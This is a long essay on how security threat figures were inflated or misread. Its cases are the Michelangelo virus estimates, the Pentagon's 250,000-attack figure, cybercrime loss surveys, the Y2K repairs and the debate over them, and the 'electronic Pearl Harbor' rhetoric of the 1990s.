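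In *The Little Virus That Didn't*, a review of the coverage for journalists, George Smith reports that McAfee gave him another basis for the projection, a study that had found the virus on 15 per cent of the computers at 600 sites. Fifteen per cent of the 35 million or more PCs then in the United States is a little over five million, which may be how the figure arose, although Smith doesn't give the calculation. The sample supports a national figure only if the 600 sites resemble the rest, and organisations in touch with an antivirus company are more likely than most to have a virus.

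McAfee told Smith that he had offered reporters "50,000 to 5 million, take your pick", and the press then reported the top of the range. The phrase "as many as five million" is accurate for any range that ends there, but few readers would guess that the low end was a hundred times smaller. On 21 February the Associated Press quoted a manager at Central Point Software, one of McAfee's competitors, who also gave five million. To readers this looked like a second estimate, but it may have been the same guess repeated. By 2 March the agency was reporting that the virus lay dormant in an estimated five million computers, and television presenters read the sentence out.

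Aryeh Goretsky, who worked at McAfee Associates from 1989 to 1995, remembers the original conversation differently. Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee & Michelangelo* quotes his account, in which McAfee told a reporter that he didn't know how many PCs had the virus. McAfee said it could be 5,000 or five million, and that there was too little data to be certain. In this version, five million was never an estimate. That is plausible for the first call, but McAfee had almost a month to correct the figure, and on 2 March he told viewers of the *Today* show that "there are over a million systems infected now". That was about a fifth of the headline number, but still far more than the number of infections found.

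On 6 March little happened. The Associated Press and USA Today tried to track the virus and found a few thousand afflicted computers worldwide. That count included 2,400 at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, where only 400 machines had any virus and few had Michelangelo. AT&T lost data on two of its roughly 250,000 PCs, whereas an infection rate of 15 per cent would have meant 37,500 infected machines. McAfee now estimated 10,000 cases. He had counted calls from victims and guessed that they made up 5 per cent of the total, which implies about 500 calls. Alan Solomon, a British antivirus developer, estimated 5,000 to 10,000, and a later account by Stanford students gives 20,000. These are guesses too, but the highest is one 250th of five million.

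McAfee said that precautions had helped to limit the damage, and John Schneidawind of USA Today went further, saying that everyone's PC would have crashed without the coverage. This is the preparedness paradox again, but Michelangelo is easier to check than most cases because a program that removes a virus also reports finding it. If people had cleaned millions of PCs by 6 March, they would have noticed millions of infections. McAfee was receiving about 120 reports a day. Symantec said that more than 250,000 people had obtained its free program to remove the virus. Even if all of them had found Michelangelo, they would have made up only about 5 per cent of five million. The precautions probably did save thousands of disks.

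Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM used a better method. They followed virus incidents over several years in a large, stable population of PCs whose size they knew, so they could calculate an infection rate. In 1993 they reported that a surprisingly small share of machines in well-protected businesses were infected, and that only a small fraction of known viruses ever appeared in real incidents. The rate elsewhere was probably higher, because companies that monitor their computers closely are also likely to remove viruses quickly. But a figure like McAfee's could be right only if unprotected computers were infected far more often than the ones IBM tracked.

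The scare's effect on antivirus sales is harder to determine. McAfee denied profiting, calling the coverage "the worst thing conceivable for our business, short-term", because his company relied on voluntary payments and its staff spent their time answering calls from people who hadn't paid. Martin Tibor, a data recovery consultant who had called reporters partly to find work, said he gained one client. Much of the software was free. A computer centre at the University of Hamburg received 28 mailbags of requests for its free tool, according to Cluley's *Memories of the Michelangelo virus*.

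But free programs are also advertising. Symantec's free tool dealt only with Michelangelo, and the company announced it alongside a full-page advertisement about the virus. The retailer Egghead sold a Michelangelo edition of Norton AntiVirus for $4.99. Leading Edge, which had shipped the virus, began supplying antivirus software with every computer, and so did another manufacturer. McAfee Associates expected revenue of more than $20 million that year and went public in October. The vendors' own accounts aren't enough to tell whether 1992 broke the earlier trend, which would require annual sales figures for the whole industry.

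Some people in the industry gave sensible estimates. Peter Tippett, whose company also made antivirus software, told the Associated Press that a user was more likely to spill coffee on the keyboard than to get Michelangelo. Charles Rutstein of a for-profit security association told reporters to expect no more than 10,000 infected computers worldwide, an estimate that turned out to be close.

### 250,000 attacks on the Pentagon

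In May 1996 the GAO reported that the Defense Department might have suffered as many as 250,000 computer attacks in the previous year. GAO's *Information Security* (1996) attributes the estimate to the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which ran the department's networks. DISA believed that installations missed most attacks and failed to report many of those they noticed. It therefore relied on its own tests. Since 1992 its staff had tried to break into the department's computers over the Internet 38,000 times, with these results:

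- They got in 65 per cent of the time, or about 24,700 times.
- The organisations under test noticed 988 of these break-ins, about 4 per cent.
- They reported 267 of the 988 to DISA, about 27 per cent.

The GAO concluded from this that only about one successful attack in 150 drew a response. The 267 reports work out to one for every 142 of the 38,000 attempts, but one for every 93 successful break-ins. The GAO's ratio therefore roughly matches the rate for all attempts rather than the rate for successful ones.

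Multiplying the number of real reports by the number of attacks each report represents gives an estimate of the number of real attacks. Installations officially reported 559 attacks in 1995.

| Attacks behind each report | Where the number comes from | Estimated attacks in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| 93 | Successful test break-ins ÷ test reports | About 52,000 |
| 142 | All test attempts ÷ test reports | About 80,000 |
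| 150 | The GAO's rounded figure | About 84,000 |
| 447 | What it takes to reach 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 500 | A reporting rate of 0.2 per cent | About 280,000 |

The test results give at most a third of the famous figure. Rick Smith (1996), who worked at a computer security company, did the same calculation within weeks of the report in *Re: CIA Fears UmpTeen InfoNukes*, a message to the cypherpunks mailing list. He got less than 84,000 and couldn't tell where the extra factor of three came from. He also complained about how quickly the press turned an upper bound into a hard number.

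In 1998, George Smith, the critic of the Michelangelo coverage, reported an explanation in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Kenneth Bacon, the Pentagon's spokesman, had acknowledged that 250,000 was an estimate. DISA had received reports of about 500 incidents, believed that only 0.2 per cent of intrusions were reported, and so multiplied by 500. A GAO web page summarising the 1996 report also gives one attack in 500, where the report itself gives one in 150. The extra factor of three therefore comes from using a reporting rate of 0.2 per cent when DISA's own tests implied 0.7 per cent. Bacon's explanation leaves open why DISA chose the lower rate.

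Even 84,000 depends on the assumption that real intruders were as hard to spot as DISA's testers, and that every part of the department reported at the same rate. The GAO noted that the Air Force was better than the Army and Navy at detecting attacks. A service that detects more attacks also files more reports, and those reports need a smaller multiplier. Suppose the Air Force supplied half of the 559 reports and detected one attack in 20. It would then have faced about 5,600 attacks, compared with the 42,000 or so that a multiplier of 150 gives. But a professional spy might be harder to notice than a DISA employee running a test, which would make the true figure higher.

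The definition of "attack" was as much of a problem as the arithmetic. Jack Brock, who oversaw the report, told senators that some attacks were only attempts to gather information, or came from the curious. In the same GAO testimony, he said that one Air Force base, Wright-Patterson, received 3,000 to 4,000 attempts to access information each month, or 36,000 to 48,000 a year. If every such attempt counts as an attack, 250,000 for the whole department may well be too low, but if only break-ins count, it is almost certainly far too high. Kevin Ziese, who led the investigation of a well-known 1994 break-in at the Air Force's Rome Laboratory, called the figure bogus, saying it included users' honest mistakes and harmless requests for information about other users. Counts of AI-found vulnerabilities depend just as much on what is counted.

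The confusion reached the newspapers on the first day. The GAO report's opening summary stated that attacks succeeded 65 per cent of the time, and the report explained only later that this rate came from tests. The Associated Press took 65 per cent of 250,000 and reported that hackers "infiltrate Pentagon computers more than 160,000 times a year". This applied the success rate of government testers to a guess at the number of attempts by everyone else, including people who had only been looking around. In the New York Times, *Report Warns of Security Threats Posed by Computer Hackers* (Shenon, 1996) kept the words "as many as" but also applied the 65 per cent to real attacks. The GAO's online summary of Brock's testimony wrongly gave 250,000 as the number of computer systems attacked. A newsletter of the IEEE, the engineers' institute, was more careful, calling the 250,000 "probes" and adding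 that the number was acknowledged to be only a guess.

The guess stayed in use for years. A speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing in the next Congress cited it and correctly called it an estimate. In early 1999, Major General John Campbell was still putting attacks at 250,000 a year, according to Nextgov's *Intercepts* (2000). Campbell commanded the Joint Task Force for Computer Network Defense, which the department had created partly in response to the GAO's findings.

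At the end of 1998 the Defense Department installed devices to monitor attempts on its computers, and in 1999 they helped it detect 22,144 attempts to probe, scan, break into, infect or disable them. HeraldNet's *Defense gets e-attacked* reports that about 3 per cent (more than 600) caused temporary shutdowns or other damage, and about 1 per cent (roughly 200) were break-ins to unclassified systems. HPCwire (2001) overstated what this count meant too, describing it as the number of times hackers had "stung" the Pentagon and treating a similar count for 2000 as break-ins.

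The monitors would have missed the most skilful intruders, and the count depended on whether staff logged a scan of ten thousand machines as one attempt or ten thousand. Still, the 162,500 successful attacks that the Associated Press calculated for 1995 would be about 800 times the number of break-ins detected in 1999, when far more people were online. GAO officials had expected reported attacks to rise from 559 to 14,000 by 1999, according to Route Fifty's *Cyberattacks on DOD networks are rising fast* (1997). The actual count was higher, though the new devices would have picked up many probes that installations had not previously reported.

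The tests were good evidence for a simpler claim that involved no multiplication. DISA's staff had broken in about 24,700 times, and their targets had noticed one break-in in 25. That was alarming enough to justify the better training, compulsory reporting and monitoring equipment that the GAO recommended. The Rome Laboratory case also supported the claim. Two hackers controlled the laboratory's support systems for several days in 1994 before being noticed by the Air Force, which took at least three days to detect them and put the cost at over $500,000 for that one site.

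### Losses scaled up from surveys

Estimates of what cybercrime costs a country often come from surveys. A research team asks a sample of people how much they have lost and scales up the answers. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, set out the calculation. Both worked at Microsoft's research division. In words, it is:

total loss = (sum of the losses reported ÷ number of respondents) × population

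The expression in brackets is the sample mean. With 1,000 respondents and 200 million adults, each respondent stands for 200,000 people. If one respondent falsely claims to have lost $50,000, the sample mean rises by $50 and the national total by $10 billion, even if the other 999 answer honestly. Florêncio and Herley compare this with a basic rule of secure programming, which is never to trust user input. They suggest that a programmer would be ashamed to leave out such a check, but people who estimate cybercrime do it all the time.

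False answers matter less in an opinion poll, where those in one direction partly cancel those in the other. In a loss survey, most people have lost nothing and can't report a loss below zero, so their false answers can only raise the total. A victim who hides a $50,000 loss lowers the total by $10 billion, as much as a non-victim who invents one raises it, but there are far fewer victims to hide a loss than non-victims to invent one. Florêncio and Herley found evidence that a few very high answers dominate most surveys, and that as few as one or two can account for most of the estimate.

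The "sex" in their title refers to surveys of sexual behaviour, which have the same problem. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, the average number of opposite-sex partners must be the same for both, yet surveys usually give a higher figure for men. As The Register (2011) put it, a few self-styled Don Juans can distort the figures. Researchers on sexual behaviour can detect the error by comparing men's and women's answers, but cybercrime researchers have no survey of criminals' income to compare with victims' reported losses.

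Errors can push the total in either direction:

| Error | Effect on the total |
|---|---|
| Someone who lost nothing invents a loss, or a victim exaggerates one | Up |
| Victims are keener than other people to answer the survey | Up |
| Respondents include losses from earlier years, or money that a bank has since refunded | Up |
| The researchers count the same loss twice, as the FBI did with locked phones | Up |
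| Embarrassed victims refuse to take part or answer "nothing" | Down |
| Victims haven't noticed the theft | Down |
| The researchers discard the highest answers, and some of these are true | Down |
| The sample is too small to include the rare people with very large losses | Usually down, occasionally far up |

A survey can greatly overestimate the share of people who have lost money if victims are more likely to respond. Suppose 10 people in every 1,000 have lost money, and all 10 answer the survey but only a quarter of the other 990 do. Nearly 4 per cent of the roughly 258 respondents are then victims, so the estimate is almost four times the true rate of 1 per cent, even if everybody has told the truth.

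Surveys measure rare, large losses badly even when every respondent answers accurately. Suppose one adult in 100,000 loses $1 million, so that the true total for 200 million adults is $2 billion. A survey of 1,000 people has about a 1 per cent chance of including a victim. About 99 surveys in 100 will therefore estimate the total at zero, and about one in 100 will estimate it at $200 billion. The estimates are correct on average over many surveys, but no single survey comes close to the true total. If newspapers and vendors are more interested in $200 billion than in zero, readers will hear about the estimate that is a hundred times too high.

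Florêncio and Herley concluded that nobody should have faith in any of these estimates. The true losses are therefore unknown and could be larger than a given survey suggests. Their colleague Shostack had already written that security surveys had too many flaws to be useful evidence, but in *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (2011) he suggested "perhaps, a small exception". An exception is well justified when a question has a limited range of answers. If a survey asks 1,000 people whether they lost any money to online crime, a false "yes" adds 0.1 percentage points to the result, which is the most any one answer can add. Reported sums of money have no such limit, so researchers have to go back to the few respondents who account for most of the total and ask to see a bank statement.

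## The year 2000 problem

The loss and attack figures of the 1980s and 1990s were guesses about past events, but the year 2000 problem, or Y2K, required guessing how many of the world's computer programs would mishandle dates after 31 December 1999 and how much harm that would do. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs before anyone had a good answer. Very little went wrong, even in countries that had spent little, and people still disagree about how much of the spending was necessary.

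### The fault

Memory was expensive in the early decades of business computing, so programmers saved space by storing only the last two digits of the year. A program calculated an age or a period by subtracting one two-digit year from another, which works as long as both years belong to the same century:

- In 1999, a customer born in 1935 is 99 − 35 = 64 years old.
- In 2000, the same customer is 00 − 35 = −35 years old.

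The same error affects interest calculations. Someone who borrows $1,000 in July 1999 at 5 per cent simple interest owes $50 in interest a year later. The program calculates the period as 00 − 99 = −99 years and the interest as −$4,950, as if the lender owed the borrower that amount.

The effect of the negative number depended on the rest of the code. One program might stop, while another might drop the minus sign, treat a 65-year-old as 35 and refuse them a pension. Date comparisons also failed, because programs treated 00 as earlier than 99. In Sweden, IKEA's store card system rejected cards as out of date, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Some programs also failed to treat 2000 as a leap year. A year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, as 2000 is, and a programmer who knew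 only that such years are usually not leap years would leave out 29 February.

The fault was easy to understand, but owners couldn't tell how badly it affected a particular system without examining it. Two payroll programs that print identical payslips may store dates differently, and much of the code was decades old and poorly documented. A reader commenting on *The misallocation of scepticism* (John Q 2006), a blog post critical of the spending, pointed out that every owner of significant old software had to assume it was faulty and audit it. Another reader thought it was enough to set the clock to a minute before midnight on 31 December 1999 and watch. That works well for a desktop computer but poorly for a payroll system that exchanges files with a bank whose clock still shows the real date. It also won't reveal a fault in an annual report until someone runs the report.

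In February 1999, after ten hearings, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) told colleagues that it could not predict what would happen on 1 January 2000 because "the data simply does not exist."

### How organisations repaired their systems

Year 2000 work began with an inventory. Young's *Reflection on Y2K* (2000), which draws on nearly three years of managing Year 2000 projects, describes firms that thought they knew what systems they owned but needed months to establish it. The Pentagon did not know how many mission-critical systems, those it could not operate without, it had. It eventually counted 2,101.

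Programmers then had several ways to correct a faulty system. They could rewrite it to store four-digit years, which was the most reliable repair but required more memory and changes to every file that held a date. They could replace it, though new software could have the same fault. Young came across a system written in 1999 that still used two-digit years. Or they could use windowing, which keeps two-digit years and assigns the century based on a pivot year. In the version The Conversation describes, 00 to 50 are read as 2000 to 2050 and 51 to 99 as 1951 to 1999.

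Windowing was cheap, but it postponed the fault to the pivot year and could create new ones. A thirty-year mortgage from 1990 ends in 2020, which a bank's software would store as 20. If one part of the software uses 30 as its pivot and another uses 15, the first reads this date as 1920 and the second as 2020. In a comment on John Q's post, an auditor who worked on Y2K code in 1999 reported seeing many such bugs that the repairs had introduced. Many organisations outside the United States set their clocks back, which also postponed a proper repair.

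According to Young, testing took between 50 and 80 per cent of the total effort because firms had to test nearly everything they owned, including the parts they hadn't changed, and then their connections with every client and supplier. In 1998 the GAO urged the White House to put a single agency in charge of end-to-end tests for each top-priority government service. These tests cover the whole process, from the first input to the final output, across every organisation involved.

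The last step was a contingency plan for whatever the tests had missed. Organisations prepared manual procedures and put extra staff on standby over New Year. The Pentagon wrote a backup plan for each of its mission-critical systems.

Dorobek (1999) reported in *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says* that the federal government had repaired 99 per cent of its mission-critical systems by November 1999. That figure relied on the agencies' own reports and their own definitions of a critical system.

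### Forecasts and spending

Forecasts became milder as testing progressed. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected failures in 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips, the processors built into lifts, pumps and medical devices. These chips alarmed people because fixing them usually meant replacing the hardware. By the last quarter of 1999, test results pointed to a failure rate of 0.001 per cent, or ten chips in a million instead of at least 20,000.

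In the final months, American officials gave calm and accurate forecasts for their own country. John Koskinen, chair of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, told Congress in November that power grids, telephone networks, banks and transport would make the transition successfully, although "not every system will be fixed", according to International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999). CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns* reports that Bill Clinton expected "no major national breakdowns".

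Forecasts about other countries were much worse. The State Department issued a travel advisory for Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova. Taskforce 2000, a British business body, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks. Paraguay's own Y2K coordinator expected martial law. The Senate committee later admitted that hardly anything was known about how far other countries had automated their power and telephone systems, and Hamre, the deputy secretary of defence, thought Pentagon analysts had assumed the rest of the world did business as Americans did. These warnings come closer to threat inflation than the domestic ones because they were made so confidently on so little evidence.

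The estimates of what everyone spent came from several places:

| Estimate by | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| US Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| US Commerce Department | US government and business | About $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation (IDC) | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner Group, a consultancy | United States | $150 billion to $225 billion |
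| Australian government | Australia | A$12 billion |
| Gartner Group | World | $300 billion |
| IDC | World | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |

Only the first figure is based on anything like accounts. Many organisations budgeted by multiplying their lines of code by a price, and published prices ranged from 50 cents to $3 a line. Young adds that many companies found it almost impossible to track what they actually spent at that level of detail. The totals also include new computers that firms would have bought a year or two later anyway, as the Commerce Department acknowledged.

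John Quiggin, an Australian economist who publicly doubted the danger before 2000, also doubts his government's figure for spending across the whole economy. That figure is 22 times the A$544 million cost of the federal programme. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) finds it hard to believe because federal agencies had been the most thorough.

### What failed

The Senate committee collected hundreds of reports of failures from around the world. Owners corrected most of them quickly, and none caused serious disruption. Eight hundred slot machines in Delaware shut down because they read the date as 1 January 1900. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, sent out $50 million in payments one day late. Hundreds of customers in Knoxville got utility bills that were due in 1900 or 2099. The most worrying entry is a system failure at a Ukrainian nuclear power plant that cut its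 output by 45 per cent. The committee couldn't verify the reports or establish whether Y2K had caused each failure, and its list includes power cuts and heating failures that may have had nothing to do with dates.

The repairs caused some of the failures. Ameritech, a telephone company, updated its software for 2000 and introduced so many errors into the government listings of the Milwaukee directory that it agreed to reprint the listings.

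The best-known case of this kind involved American spy satellites. At about midnight Greenwich Mean Time, a ground station that processed their data stopped working. Hamre told reporters on 1 January that staff never lost control of the satellites but could not read their data for two to three hours (Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing*, 2000). Staff then switched to a backup procedure, which Murray (2000) in *Defense* says began at about half of normal capacity, and restored the normal system on Sunday, 2 January. The Pentagon denied a *Chicago Tribune* report that the photographic satellites had been all but blind for nearly three days.

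The station ran continuously and had no duplicate for testing, so engineers had tested the new code in sections, which turned out to be incompatible. At a Department of Defense briefing on 13 January, spokesman Kenneth Bacon compared the station to an artificial lung that nobody can stop to test a new part. A reporter asked why the Pentagon had not scheduled a short stoppage for a full test if other intelligence systems covered the gap as well as Bacon claimed. Bacon answered that officials had expected the repair to work.

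Hamre defended the Pentagon's $3.6 billion programme partly by pointing to how quickly the right people had restored the station. That is a good argument for standby staff and backup plans, but a weaker one for the code repairs, since a repair had caused the failure. The consequences also depended on luck. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists told Randle (2000), in *Blind Spy*, that the failure would have been a real problem in a major military crisis.

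The most harmful failure that investigators have documented occurred at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England, where software estimated a pregnant woman's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome partly from her age. From 4 January to 24 May 2000 it calculated the ages wrongly, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, which summarises the official inquiry. The hospital told about 150 women that their risk was low when it was high. Four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others had later abortions than they would have had with a correct result.

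Staff had noticed that the results looked odd but attributed this to a different mix of women coming for the test. The inquiry concluded that the service's good record had made them overconfident. A routine audit found the error after more than four months.

### Quiggin's argument for fixing on failure

Quiggin argues that most of the money spent on the problem was wasted, and that governments could have known this in time. He published the main points in the Australian press in 1999, so his argument does not depend on hindsight.

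Quiggin starts from the observation that countries and firms that did little fared about as well as those that did a lot. His main example is Italy, whose official Y2K committee first met in February 1999. The committee's head estimated late that year that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the bug was, and the country repaired only critical systems. Yet Italy entered 2000 without serious trouble, as did small businesses and schools in countries that had spent heavily. The President's Council explained the lack of trouble among small firms by noting that more than 70 per cent of companies in surveys had already had Y2K glitches before 2000 and had fixed them without the public noticing. Quiggin takes this as an admission that fix on failure, repairing a system when it breaks instead of checking and correcting it in advance, had worked.

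He also argues that the evidence had pointed this way before the end of 1999. Accounting and payroll systems look ahead, and many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so failures should have begun early. Gartner also expected early failures. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004), a longer working paper, gives Gartner's forecast as 35 per cent of failures in 1999, 10 per cent on 1 January and 55 per cent during the rest of 2000. On those figures, 2000 would bring nearly twice as many failures as 1999. Nobody had reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, so the same ratio implied none in 2000.

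This is a good argument against predictions of collapse, but it is less precise than it looks. If critical failures occur independently and the true average is three a year, there is still about a 5 per cent chance of a year without any (e<sup>−3</sup> ≈ 0.05). A 1999 without critical failures is therefore compatible with an average of three, which would become five or six in 2000 under Gartner's split. Quiggin distrusts Gartner's other forecasts. The 1999 record also covers systems that programmers had already been repairing for years, so it can't show what would have happened to unrepaired ones.

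Quiggin writes that evidence from early 1999 should have been enough, but later in the same article he writes that it was decisive by mid-1999. Much of the evidence he relies on could only have come from the middle of the year or later, when organisations had already committed much of the money. His criticism therefore applies best to the last six months of spending and to the checking of minor equipment, which continued until the end.

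Social and technical systems already tolerated computer errors. Level-crossing barriers, for example, close when the power fails. Designers could hardly have made embedded devices depend on the correct date, because changing a battery would have reset it. This is probably why the tests found so few faulty chips. Quiggin goes too far, however, when he calls leap-year faults such a remote possibility that taking them seriously showed how far the mania had gone. According to DVIDS's *Y2K*, Pentagon tests over 18 months uncovered almost as many leap-year faults as rollover faults.

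Quiggin concludes that fix on failure was the better policy for most systems, except a few mission-critical ones that must respond continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation equipment. The auditor who commented on his post, which he published as John Q, supports his view of how severe the bugs were. The auditor had seen about 10,000 separate date bugs in eight months and wrote that most of them would not have crashed anything.

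Quiggin attributes the overspending to incentives. Anyone who advised waiting would be blamed for a failure and get little credit for the money saved, while anyone who advised a full repair could say it had worked if nothing happened. The risk of lawsuits strengthened these incentives in English-speaking countries, since a jury would have little sympathy for a company that had knowingly ignored the bug. Young, who thinks the money was well spent, agrees about the incentives. Some companies started work only after their directors learned that they could be personally liable.

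### The replies

Defenders of the spending say that low spenders still had some protection. Microsoft and other suppliers repaired their products for everyone, and multinational companies helped their partners abroad. Motorola, for example, paid for support staff to keep paging and radio networks running in Italy over New Year. Late starters could also use American diagnostic tools and learn from others' mistakes. Quiggin answers that this doesn't fit the official account, in which owners had to check vast numbers of individual devices, and that if copying others worked so well, Australia should have done it too.

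Both sides are partly right, because the effect of shared patches depends on the software. A shop that runs a standard accounting package benefits from the supplier's repair, but other organisations' repairs can't correct a bank's own forty-year-old code. The Sheffield program was closer to the bank's code because, according to The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*, no other British hospital used it for that purpose.

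Some American failures test the shared-patch reply better than the comparison with Italy does. Merchants who hadn't installed a free upgrade to a card-payment program called CyberCash charged their customers twice. A trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an upgrade to its accounting package couldn't open its accounts. Users of the same software who had installed the upgrades presumably had no such trouble. The bug was therefore real, and patches protected only those who installed them. But owners would notice these failures and could correct them in days by installing the upgrade, which is how fix on failure should work.

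Another reply is that low spenders depended less on computers. Robin Guenier, who ran Taskforce 2000, argues in *Y2K aftermath*, a column from early 2000, that developing countries had fewer systems that could fail and more practice in coping with failures. This is convincing for Paraguay, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were widespread. Guenier says the governments and large companies of Italy and Spain did deal with the bug, though the governments were less public about it. He concedes that companies may have spent too much, given how few problems appeared anywhere.

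Guenier also compares the spending to fire insurance, which nobody regrets buying just because their house didn't burn down. No insurer would cover Y2K losses except on nearly impossible terms, so even insurers found the risk too uncertain to price. The analogy justifies some spending in 1997 but doesn't settle how much was warranted in late 1999. Guenier notes that no major organisation he knew of had scaled its project down as it learned more. He offers this as proof that the uncertainty lasted to the end, but the incentives Quiggin describes would produce the same result.

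Finally, some failures went unreported. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain, Canada and Germany, had reported no incidents to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, although reliable news services had described several in those countries. Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, told the Senate that many people abroad were simply embarrassed, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Unreported failures make the low spenders' record look better than it was, but they mostly support Quiggin's argument, because a failure that a firm can hide is usually one it could withstand.

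Sheffield is the exception, and it shows a weakness in Quiggin's rule. He would have left the screening program to be fixed on failure because it didn't need to respond continuously. But its wrong results looked ordinary, and nobody can fix a failure they haven't noticed. A better test would be whether someone would spot a wrong answer before it did harm. By that test, a hospital's risk calculator needs checking in advance and a microwave oven doesn't, although a government body on whose board Quiggin sat officially advised checking microwaves.

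Quiggin has since moved some way towards the programmers' view. Under his post *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, a software engineer described faults that would have affected laboratory tests for millions of patients in Queensland. Quiggin accepted that the repairs had been a success in large organisations with mission-critical systems, but maintained that advice designed for those organisations had wasted a great deal of other people's time and money.

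### What the comparison between countries can establish

The comparison refutes the claim that any country without a massive programme would collapse. It doesn't show that repair was unnecessary, because no country with many computers left them unrepaired. By IDC's estimates, the United States spent $134 billion and had about a quarter of the world's computer assets, while the rest of the world spent $186 billion. These figures are rough, but they imply that the United States spent a little over twice as much as everyone else relative to its computers. The gap with Italy was certainly larger, since the rest of the world includes heavy spenders such as Britain and Canada, and some analysts put Denmark and the Netherlands level with the United States per head. Even so, the comparison is between a lot of repair and a moderate amount, most of it on the most important systems. It can suggest that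 the additional spending achieved little, but it can't show what the initial spending achieved.

Outcomes are as uncertain as spending. The Senate committee listed malfunctions at more than 15 per cent of small businesses in France and computer failures at about 5 per cent of private firms in Britain, which had spent more. The difference is consistent with preparation having worked, but one figure covers small businesses and the other private firms in general, and the surveys may have counted different things. Taken at face value, the figures would mean that preparation prevented problems at about one British firm in ten, and French firms evidently survived such problems.

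Comparing similar firms within one country would tell us more, ideally firms with the same software but different amounts of preparation. Quiggin complains that no government carried out a serious evaluation of this kind. Australia published 17 pages on a programme that had supposedly cost A$12 billion, and the President's Council published about 30 pages plus appendices. Officials could claim that the lack of serious failures proved the work had succeeded, which is the preparedness paradox. They had little reason to pay for a study that might contradict them. UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000) quotes Koskinen's claim that without repairs the telephone and financial systems "would simply have not functioned". He was probably right about the large, old systems in those industries, since they constantly calculate with dates. The evidence doesn't support the same claim about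 most of the smaller systems that organisations checked.

### Laws, bodies and inventories

Most of the official bodies set up for the Y2K problem closed on time. The President's Council, which Clinton created in February 1998, stayed on to watch for leap-year trouble and closed on 31 March 2000. Its Information Coordination Center, with a staff of 175 to 200, worked around the clock from 30 December to 3 January, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000). The center collected reports from each industry and rated the industry green, yellow or red. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which the World Bank had funded, was due to close the next day. These bodies existed to deal with a fixed deadline, and no threat remained for them to address once it had passed.

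Congress passed two laws in response. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 addressed companies' fear of being sued if they told customers a product was safe and turned out to be wrong. Because of that fear, lawyers had been reviewing every statement before it went out. The act limited liability for statements made in good faith and eased antitrust worries about competitors sharing information. The Y2K Act of July 1999, which applied only to failures before 2003, aimed to discourage frivolous lawsuits and to get the parties to correct a fault before going to court. Some in the industry had predicted legal bills of twice the cost of the repairs, but these never came. There were so few failures to sue over that it is impossible to say how much the Y2K Act helped.

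The disclosure act had more influence on later practice than the liability law. The government needed facts that only private companies held, and got them by offering legal protection instead of issuing orders. The Council had set up more than 20 working groups that paired federal agencies with trade associations. The Senate committee recommended keeping these partnerships and using them to protect critical infrastructure from attack. In 2002 Congress gave similar protection to companies that volunteered information about weaknesses in their infrastructure.

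The inventories may have been the most useful result for the organisations themselves. Many had a complete list of their hardware and software for the first time, and some also had documentation and a separate place to test changes. Hamre said that the Pentagon had probably never understood its command-and-control systems so well, and he planned to base about a quarter of a billion dollars of new security work on this knowledge. Young and the Senate committee praised these benefits within months of the rollover, too early to know whether anyone would keep the lists up to date. The repairs had also given outside contractors sudden access to sensitive systems, and the GAO criticised the Federal Aviation Administration for letting foreign nationals work on software critical to air safety.

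## Predictions of an electronic Pearl Harbor and the agencies that followed

In the years when people were preparing for the Y2K bug, American officials also predicted a surprise attack by computer on the country's power, telephones and banks. Unlike Y2K, the predicted attack had no date after which people could count what had failed, and nobody had ever seen such an attack. The case for preparing therefore rested largely on invented scenarios, war games and break-ins that proved smaller than they first looked. The federal government still acted on it, setting up a presidential commission, a system of information-sharing centres and eventually a military command.

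### A phrase for getting attention

The security writer Winn Schwartau coined "electronic Pearl Harbor" while testifying to Congress in 1991, according to a profile of him in the *Journal of Information Warfare*. By 1995 contractors were using the phrase. Elon University's collection of early predictions includes one by Ronald Gove of Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), who believed that the country was "facing an electronic Pearl Harbor" and that an attacker needed little more than a PC, a modem and patience. SAIC sold computer security and advice on information warfare. George Smith pointed out in *Issues in Science and Technology* that an SAIC executive vice president was a primary author of a January 1997 Defense Science Board report, which urged the government to put $580 million into private research on the problem.

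The phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" reached the newspapers in June 1996, after John Deutch, the director of the CIA, used it before a Senate committee. He said he didn't know "whether we will face an electronic Pearl Harbor", although he was sure that some very unpleasant incidents lay ahead (Air Force Magazine, 1996). The next day's *Daily News*, quoted in Techdirt's *The Politicians Who Cried 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' Wolf*, left out his uncertainty and had him warning that hackers "could launch 'electronic Pearl Harbor' cyber attacks". Senator Sam Nunn also used the phrase, citing the Pentagon's figure of 250,000 attacks a year and adding that more than half had succeeded, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War in Cyberspace* (1998). That success rate came from the government's own testers, and the number of attacks was a guess.

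Richard Clarke, the White House official in charge of protecting infrastructure, said the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" was useful "to get people's attention" (Clarke, 1998). He was speaking on 7 December 1998, the anniversary of the Japanese attack, and added that there were important differences between Pearl Harbor and the computer threat.

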